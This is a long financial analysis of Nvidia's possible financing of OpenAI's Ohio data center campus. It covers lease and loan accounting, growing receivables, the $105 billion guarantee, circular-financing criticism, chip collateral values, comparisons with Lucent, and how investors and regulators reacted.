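The earlier lease, with rent of $9.1 billion a year for five years, would fail the second test because the payments would be worth $36.3 billion today, or 83% of the price. The lease would still count as a sale if the chips had a useful life of six years, since it would cover 83% of that time, but it would count as a rental if they lasted seven years, since it would cover only 71%. Nvidia's first-year revenue could therefore be about $36 billion or $9 billion, depending on an estimate of how long the chips will last.

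If an SPV bought the chips with outside money, Nvidia could record the sale at delivery as long as it didn't control the SPV, because a company can't record a sale to a business whose accounts it combines with its own. Nvidia said in its 10-Q that it does not have to combine its accounts with those of the infrastructure financiers it has invested in.

With a guarantee, Nvidia would also receive the cash early and could record most of the price as revenue. It would have to subtract the guarantee's estimated value from that revenue and show it as a liability. A promise to buy the chips back carries more accounting risk, because Nvidia would have to treat the sale as a lease or a loan if the buyback price were attractive enough that the owner would probably take it.

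The table applies these rules to one IT-GW of chips, ignoring interest income and any allowance for losses.

| How OpenAI gets the chips | Nvidia's chip revenue in the first year | Cash Nvidia receives in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays in cash | $43.75 billion | $43.75 billion |
| Nvidia lends for five years | $43.75 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Nvidia leases, counted as a sale | About $36.3 billion | $9.1 billion |
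| Nvidia leases, counted as a rental | $9.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Outside lenders pay, with Nvidia's guarantee | $43.75 billion, less the guarantee's value | $43.75 billion |

A loan from Nvidia would create the widest gap between revenue and cash, almost $33 billion in the first year. Outside financing would largely remove that gap, giving Nvidia another reason to prefer it.

The SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to news reports in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and its focus is unclear. One possible subject is a change in how Nvidia reports its sales by country, and the inquiry may have nothing to do with customer financing.

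### Receivables and payment times

Even without a loan for Ohio, Nvidia is already recording sales faster than it collects the cash for them. Receivables are the money customers owe for goods they have received. Dividing receivables by the quarter's revenue and multiplying by the number of days in the quarter gives a rough measure of how long customers take to pay.

Nvidia's receivables were $33.4 billion in October 2025, or 53 days of sales, according to Boardroom Alpha. They were $40.7 billion in April 2026, according to Nvidia's accounts. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculated that the time customers took to pay then rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. By October 2026, receivables had reached $81.0 billion, or about 64 days of sales, according to the blogger Jason Lee's *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나* (2026).

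| Quarter ending | Revenue | Receivables | Days of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $33.4 billion | 53 |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $38.5 billion | 51 |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $40.7 billion | 45 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $63.1 billion | 60 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $81.0 billion | 64 |

Over the year, revenue rose 103% and receivables rose 143%. Most of the change came in the six months after April, when receivables doubled while quarterly revenue grew 42%.

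The effect on cash was clearest in the July quarter. NVIDIA (2026) reported a net profit of $59.7 billion, but its operations brought in only $24.1 billion of cash. A $22.3 billion increase in receivables accounts for more than 60% of the difference. Much of the rest came from larger inventories, advance payments, and non-cash gains on shares.

Tunguz argues that Nvidia extended payment terms to fund smaller buyers, whose purchases were growing faster than those of the largest cloud companies. But Nvidia attributes the slower payments to the longer terms it gives some investment-grade customers. If so, those payments came mainly from companies with good credit and are weak evidence that Nvidia is lending to risky customers.

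The days figure also depends on timing, because a customer that receives its chips in the last week of a quarter will usually still owe the money when the quarter ends. Nvidia began shipping its new Vera Rubin systems in the October quarter and sold $20 billion of them, so late deliveries may explain part of the latest increase. Nvidia also received $15.6 billion from customers before delivery in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier.

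A loan for Ohio would be large even compared with what Nvidia's customers already owe it. If Nvidia had financed the first 800 megawatts of chips in October, they would have owed it $116 billion instead of $81 billion.

### Who owes the money

Nvidia depends on a small number of buyers. One direct customer accounted for 16% of its revenue in the July quarter, and five accounted for 70% of its receivables, with the largest owing about $14 billion. A $35 billion loan for the first chips in Ohio would be two and a half times that.

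Nvidia's direct customers include server manufacturers and cloud companies that rent out computing power, so they are often not the companies that use the chips. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

If the company is OpenAI, it is already an important source of Nvidia's sales, but other companies owe Nvidia the money. When OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, for example, Microsoft pays for the chips and takes the risk that OpenAI won't pay its bills. Nvidia would take that risk directly if it financed the Ohio chips. Even if the campus only replaced some of OpenAI's cloud rentals and added nothing to Nvidia's total sales, Nvidia would be exposed to a weaker borrower.

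### How much demand depends on Nvidia's support

Most of Nvidia's sales appear to go to customers that don't need its financial help. Hyperscale customers, mainly the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These companies can generally pay for their own data centers. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Some of them rely on support from Nvidia, but Nvidia does not publish how much of its sales it supports.

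The division is imperfect because hyperscale companies buy some of their chips to serve AI labs. If OpenAI could no longer pay for cloud computing, those companies would probably order fewer chips too.

Nvidia acknowledges that its growth could slow because AI clouds and the companies that make AI models cannot yet get investment-grade financing.

Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that Nvidia's help for its customers makes it harder to judge the underlying demand for its chips (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly questioned in the spring how the company chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued its guarantees. In November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

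#### Supply limits

Nvidia said in August that it was short of some supplies. While the shortage lasts, another customer would probably buy any chips that OpenAI couldn't afford, so financing OpenAI would change who got the chips but add little to Nvidia's total sales.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, which is evidence that it expects to sell far more chips. The commitments also give Nvidia a reason to help customers pay for those chips, because it may be unable to cancel all of the commitments if demand is lower than expected.

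OpenAI would buy about 90% of the Ohio chips after 2028, and the shortage is weak evidence of how scarce chips will be then. Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had committed by July, all but $12 billion falls due by the end of January 2029. Chips may be plentiful after that, and financing may matter more.

#### Rival chips

OpenAI has other suppliers. In October 2025 it announced plans to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors and 10 gigawatts of chips that it was designing with Broadcom. Together, these equal the 16 gigawatts that Nvidia hopes to supply. Both are long-term plans rather than completed purchases, and OpenAI still has to find the money for them. In January 2026 OpenAI also agreed to use 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, a smaller chipmaker.

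These agreements suggest that OpenAI wants more computing than Nvidia alone is likely to supply. They also show that Nvidia has to compete for the business. AMD offered OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI would earn partly by deploying its chips. Without Nvidia's support, OpenAI might have built a smaller campus in Ohio, built it later or filled part of it with rival chips.

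Nvidia's gain depends on how many of the chips OpenAI would have bought without Nvidia's support. If OpenAI would have bought half of the $175 billion of chips for the first 4.25 IT-GW anyway, in Ohio or elsewhere, the support would add $87.5 billion of sales and about $63 billion of gross profit per generation. If OpenAI would have bought 90% of them anyway, the support would add only $12.5 billion of gross profit, while Nvidia's maximum loss on the guarantee would still be $105 billion.

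## Is this circular financing, and how safe is the collateral?

Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier's money or credit supports purchases of its own products. The signed Ohio guarantee partly fits, because Nvidia gives OpenAI no cash but uses its own credit to back a site that will hold almost nothing but Nvidia chips. A loan from Nvidia for the chips themselves would be plainly circular, because OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia's products.

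The buildings and their power supply could be good collateral for decades. The chips are much harder to judge because their rental prices have swung widely and there is very little public record of what used AI chips sell for.

### The case against Nvidia

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, responded to the July report with "Around and around we go." He wrote that Nvidia would guarantee $200 billion of ChatGPT's spending on its chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre*. This was wrong, because the guarantee was for the lease and the construction debt. Burry was also betting against Nvidia's shares, and had increased that bet on the Friday before the report.

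The charge of circular financing is serious even without the mistake. Nvidia's credit helps get the buildings financed, and almost all the chips OpenAI can then put in them are Nvidia's. Nvidia reports the sales as demand, though some might never have happened without its help.

That help could save OpenAI a lot of interest. Start-ups financing data centers often paid as much as 15%, Fortune (2025) reported, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. Nvidia's backing brought the rates for OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave closer to Microsoft's. The earlier estimate of $13.1 billion a year for the Ohio buildings and power assumed a 6% rate. At 15%, it would rise to $24.0 billion, which OpenAI might not be able to afford.

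Burry has made a more detailed case about xAI's chips, which the Valor vehicle is buying for $5.4 billion. According to The Deep Dive's *Burry Maps the Pipeline*, he argues that Nvidia put $1.9 billion into the vehicle and still recorded the full $5.4 billion as revenue. On those figures, outsiders supplied only 65% of the price.

But $1.9 billion is all the money the lenders didn't provide, so Valor's other shareholders would have paid nothing. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an analysis on a venture capital firm's website, describes a larger xAI plan of about $20 billion, with up to $2 billion from Nvidia. If Burry's figure refers to that plan, Nvidia's share is closer to a tenth.

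By late November, the criticism extended beyond individual deals. In *The Bank of Nvidia*, Dayen (2026) compares chip purchases to deposits that Nvidia then lends against.

### Who pays the rent?

In August, Nvidia answered the charge of circular financing with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The contract does provide for that, but State of AI objects that nobody was confused about it. The dispute was over whose credit made the lease possible, and the critics are right that it was Nvidia's.

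OpenAI spends more than it earns, so investors, including Nvidia, will probably cover some of the rent. Nvidia's $30 billion investment equals about 11% of the $278 billion in cash OpenAI expects to use through 2030. Other investors or lenders would therefore supply most of that cash, on top of what OpenAI's customers pay. The rent also goes to SB Energy, so very little of Nvidia's money would return to Nvidia this way.

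Nvidia could not give the same answer about a chip loan, because its own money would pay for the chips until OpenAI repaid the loan.

### Do outside lenders judge for themselves?

Nvidia presents its August 10 plan as an answer to the charge, because the six financial firms would judge each project for themselves.

This reply doesn't apply to the signed guarantee, because SB Energy's lenders can seek payment from Nvidia if OpenAI fails. Their willingness to lend is therefore weak evidence of what they think of OpenAI.

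It is a better answer for the chips, although Nvidia may still support part of their value. Suppose lenders lend $75 toward chips that cost $100, and Nvidia agrees to cover their first $25 of losses. If OpenAI failed before repaying anything, the lenders would be fully repaid as long as the chips sold for at least $50. Without Nvidia, the chips would have to sell for $75. Nvidia's support could make the lenders less careful, but they would still have $50 of their own money at risk, twice as much as Nvidia.

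State of AI's *Nvidia Wants Wall Street to Underwrite GPUs Like Toll Roads* (2026) compares the reported financing to a manufacturer's in-house lending business that takes the first losses. Such businesses have a long and mixed record in aircraft, cars and telecom equipment.

Much of the money the firms would lend would come from insurers and pension funds. Burry traces part of the xAI financing to annuities sold by Athene, an insurer affiliated with Apollo. Ben Thompson of Stratechery finds this more worrying than companies spending their own cash. In a passage that Roytburg quotes, he wrote that "safety-seeking assets" would now be paying for the boom.

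### Could another tenant take over?

Nvidia also argues that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left. Cloud companies, AI labs and ordinary businesses use its chips, and many developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google reportedly approached the US government about power for the Ohio site, so OpenAI was not the only company interested in the summer of 2026. Burke says lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, and that the hard part is the tenant. But State of AI points out that no AI campus of this size has ever come up for re-letting, so there is no comparable rent to go by.

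The timing could also be bad, because a collapse in demand for computing might be what made OpenAI fail. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could cost Nvidia:

| Market for computing | Chance of this market | Chance that OpenAI fails in it | Share of the guaranteed amount Nvidia then pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Nvidia's expected loss on the $105 billion guarantee is 7.4%, or $7.8 billion, when each market is calculated separately. Multiplying OpenAI's overall 14% chance of failing by the average payment across the two markets, 22% of the guaranteed amount, gives only 3.1%, or $3.2 billion. That figure is too low because most of the failures happen in the weak market, where Nvidia pays far more.

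OpenAI could also fail for reasons of its own. If Anthropic took most of its customers, total demand for computing might stay high, and Anthropic might want the buildings. Nvidia's guarantee would be much safer in that case.

### What is OpenAI's promise to repay worth?

OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would be worth little in a bankruptcy, as State of AI argues. If Nvidia paid $8 billion and OpenAI's creditors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back $2.4 billion, and only after SB Energy had received its full shortfall.

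But a missed payment can also trigger the guarantee while OpenAI is solvent. In 2035, for example, OpenAI might decide it no longer needs one of the older buildings and stop paying for it. Nvidia would have to cover the bill, but OpenAI has promised to repay it, so OpenAI would gain little by walking away as long as the tenant company or its parent still had money. The promise therefore protects Nvidia better if OpenAI abandons a building than if it goes bankrupt.

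### Chip rental prices

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what AI chips are worth after a few years. The figures below are per GPU per hour.

| Chip and type of rental | Date | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early 2024 | About $8 | Data Gravity |
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | About $1.70 | Nvidia and Data Gravity |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | About $2.35 | Nvidia and Data Gravity |
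| On-demand median across providers | October 2025 | About $2.00 | Nvidia |
| On-demand median across providers | June 2026 | $2.70 | Nvidia |
| B200, cloud rates | 2026 | $5.30 to $7.05 | Nvidia |

Nvidia and Data Gravity give identical H100 prices for October and March, so they probably drew on the same data. If so, Data Gravity doesn't independently confirm those prices. Nvidia doesn't name its sources.

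Nvidia's comparison also starts at a low point. The H100's rental price rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but in March it was still 71% below its level in early 2024. (The early price may be for a different type of contract, so the size of the fall is approximate.)

Nvidia gives no price for the A100, which dates from 2020, but says that customers still sign multi-year contracts for the chip and that its economic life is approaching a decade. Continued use is good evidence that old chips remain useful, but a lender also needs to know how much they earn.

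One IT-GW of the Ohio campus would hold about 350,000 GPUs. Under the earlier five-year loan at 8%, OpenAI would pay $11.0 billion a year for them, or $3.57 per GPU for every hour of the year. The building would add about $0.53 per GPU-hour, based on the earlier estimate of $13.1 billion a year for the whole campus. If the chips were busy 70% of the time, each GPU would have to bring in roughly $5.87 per hour of use to cover both, before electricity and staff.

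That is within the range Nvidia gives for the B200. The Ohio chips will be newer and should earn more at first. But if their rental price started at $10 an hour and fell as far as the H100's did by October 2025, it would end up at about $2.10. OpenAI plans to use the chips itself, so a fall in rental prices might not hurt it directly, but it would hurt the lenders if they had to find another customer.

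### Depreciation and resale

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years, while Nebius, another AI cloud company, depreciates the same hardware over four, according to Data Gravity. Nvidia has said that its customers use four to six years, based on how long chips actually last, Barchart reported. Burry and the short seller Jim Chanos estimate the chips' economic life at two to three years.

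These differences determine whether a loan is safe. The table starts with one IT-GW of chips costing $43.75 billion and reduces their value by the same amount each year. It compares their value after two years with what OpenAI or an SPV would still owe under the two loans described earlier.

| Assumed life of the chips | Value after two years | Loan for the full price ($28.2 billion owed) | Loan for 65% of the price ($18.4 billion owed) |
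|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $14.6 billion | About $14 billion short | About $4 billion short |
| Four years | $21.9 billion | About $6 billion short | Covered |
| Six years | $29.2 billion | Covered | Covered |

A depreciation schedule is an accounting estimate, and what a buyer would actually pay depends on how the chips are sold. Data Gravity cites estimates that two- to three-year-old machines could fetch 50% to 70% of their original price if the buyer kept them running where they were. A distressed sale that required removing and recertifying them might bring 30% to 50%. For one gigawatt of IT capacity in Ohio, that would be $22 billion to $31 billion in place, or $13 billion to $22 billion after removal.

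Past sales of used GPUs give little guidance on what the collateral would be worth. The broadest public record covers 10,911 used data center GPUs sold over three years for $26.3 million. That is about $2,400 each, so many were probably old or basic models. Reselling the GPUs from one gigawatt of IT capacity in Ohio would put 32 times as many on the market.

Nvidia also influences the resale value of its old chips by deciding when to release better ones. Data Gravity considers it significant that Nvidia guaranteed a minimum value for the Ohio buildings and power but not for its own chips. The August 10 plan allows for such support, but no contract is public.

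### What the rating agencies look at

The rating agency KBRA treats chips and buildings as different kinds of collateral. In *AI Compute Financings*, KBRA explains that a well-located data center with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, while newer chips can make older ones uncompetitive much sooner, even if the older ones still work. KBRA (2026) wrote in June that the main question is whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the old chips.

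Lenders therefore rely mostly on the customer's promise to pay. KBRA's *AI Credit* concludes that the quality of such debt depends less on the hardware than on how durable the cash flow is.

CoreWeave's loans are a good test of how much customers' credit affects borrowing costs, because the borrower and the hardware stayed broadly the same while the customers changed. In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against a contract with a large, creditworthy cloud company. The loan was rated A3, which is investment grade, and cost 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate. A later loan, backed by two customers without investment-grade ratings, was rated Ba2, which is junk, and cost 4.5 points above SOFR. Another, with three-year contracts, cost 5.5 points above.

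Debt secured on OpenAI's chips would probably resemble the second loan unless Nvidia or someone else supported it. Adding 2.25 points to the 5.9% fixed rate on part of the A3 loan gives about 8.2%, close to the 8% assumed for Ohio.

Data Gravity searched the agreement for one of these loans and found no mention of an appraisal, a resale value or a ratio of the loan to the chips' value. The lenders expected customers to pay off the debt before anyone had to sell a chip. The first large contracts, from 2023 and 2024, start to expire in 2027, and whether customers renew them will be better evidence of what older chips are worth.

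### Lucent and the telecom crash

Critics often compare Nvidia with the equipment makers of the telecom boom. In *The Machine Must Be Fed*, Anderson (2026) recalls routers still in their boxes.

Lucent, then a leading US maker of telephone network equipment, helped young telecom companies pay for its products. By late 2000 it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, nearly a quarter of its roughly $34 billion in annual revenue. Investors then stopped funding many of those customers. Winstar, to which Lucent had promised up to $2 billion, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

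By this measure, Nvidia is already in a similar position to Lucent. Its maximum exposure under guarantees is $118 billion, about 28% of the $424 billion in revenue it is on course to report for fiscal 2027. If Nvidia also financed all of OpenAI's Ohio chips, the debt would peak at about $240 billion. Adding the $105 billion guarantee would bring the total to about $345 billion, or 47% of annual revenue of $740 billion, which is about twice Lucent's share.

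Nvidia could absorb a loss far more easily than Lucent, whose commitments were several times its annual profit. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in the October quarter, so less than two quarters of profit would cover its maximum loss on the guarantees.

The two markets also look different. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than they could use, whereas H100 rental prices rose even though the chip had launched more than three years earlier. State of AI argues that a repeat of the fiber glut would not look like this. The price increase is reasonable evidence that today's chips are busy, but some of the companies renting them are losing money and rely on investors, as Lucent's customers did. If investors stopped funding them, demand could fall quickly.

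Old equipment would also be worth less this time if demand took years to recover. Fiber laid in 2000 was still useful when internet traffic caught up with it, but chips installed in 2028 would probably be obsolete by the late 2030s. The Ohio buildings and their power supply are more like the fiber, so guaranteeing them is safer than lending against the chips.

### How investors and analysts reacted

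Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial said the July report took roughly $250 billion, or about 5%, off Nvidia's market value, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. He also said the price of a five-year credit default swap, which insures against a default on Nvidia's bonds, rose from 40 to 82 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

At the higher price, an investor would pay $82,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds, instead of $40,000. Under the common assumption that bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the increase implies that the annual risk of default rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Investors thought Nvidia had become riskier, but they still considered a default unlikely.

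Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% on August 10, when it announced its plan to raise money from outside investors. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban warned that subsidizing customers' purchases would leave the market fragile. By August 17, the day Nvidia signed the $105 billion guarantee, the shares were trading near a record high of around $225. State of AI suggests that investors were relieved because they were comparing the guarantee with a figure of $250 billion. Ten days later, after Nvidia published strong results and the text of the guarantee, the shares closed up 8.7% at $227.98. Investors were also reacting to the results, so the rise doesn't show what they thought of the guarantee.

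Burry was not persuaded and described the market as "whistling past the graveyard", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee as 'Circular Financing'* (2026). However, he had also bought options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares rose. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on the results call that "some will call this circular financing" but that Nvidia saw it differently.

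Wall Street analysts mostly welcomed the August 10 plan. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought it eased concerns about circular financing because outsiders would provide most of the money. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw it as a move away from vendor financing, and argued that chips are good assets to lend against because other operators can use them. Traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would still be part of the financing. In *Nvidia's Risky Business*, Thompson (2026) warned that Nvidia was significantly expanding the risk of the AI buildout.

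Moore also wrote that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was mostly limited to guarantees for a couple of smaller cloud companies. That was accurate at the time, but six days later the Ohio deal raised the maximum exposure from $3.5 billion to $108.5 billion. Moore and Arya's favorable opinions also depend on outsiders supplying most of the money, so they would not apply to a deal in which Nvidia itself lent OpenAI up to $350 billion.

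### Nvidia's own doubts

Some of the strongest support for the critics comes from inside Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Kress had pushed back as Jensen Huang took the company further into large AI investments. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Dina's *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (2026), Nvidia reduced the Ohio guarantee after she became skeptical of the deal. By the end of August, Nvidia had paused some other deals.

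According to the same article, Huang told his finance team that big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. If so, Nvidia had a reason to help weaker customers buy chips made from the surplus, much as the critics suspect.

But Nvidia said publicly in August that it was short of some supplies, and in October Huang reportedly told cloud executives that Elon Musk would happily take all their capacity. These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the earlier evidence, since Nvidia could have too much of one component and too little of another.

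Kress, who became interim chief executive in November, told analysts that month that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If so, the guarantee would have no value until OpenAI had made progress on buying its chips. But the unredacted parts of the contract contain no such condition, and Kress may have been referring to Nvidia's guarantees for smaller cloud companies.

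### Regulators and the wider financial system

Central banks have begun to treat AI debt as a possible threat to financial stability. According to Roach (2026), in *Meet Your Overlords*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed the rapid growth of that debt, circular financing and complex financial obligations in a speech on November 16, drawing on the Fed's Financial Stability Report of November 13. Roach adds that two other major central banks addressed similar risks at around the same time.

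The amounts are large enough to explain the concern. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related borrowing makes up nearly a quarter of new U.S. investment-grade debt, Roytburg reports. Google, another chip supplier, also backs other companies with its credit and has guaranteed roughly $44 billion of their data center rent, according to The Next Web.

Spreading the debt among banks, insurers and chipmakers limits what any one of them can lose, but they all still depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, customers could miss payments, chips could lose value and guarantors could face claims, all in the same year.

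US securities regulators have made this kind of borrowing easier. When a company packages loans into bonds, the rules generally require it to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has a reason to check the loans. SEC staff concluded in July that certain data center debt falls outside those rules, according to Hong. On a $35 billion deal for the first Ohio chips, the company packaging the debt might not have to keep $1.75 billion of the risk. Investors would then depend more on their own checks and on any support Nvidia offered.
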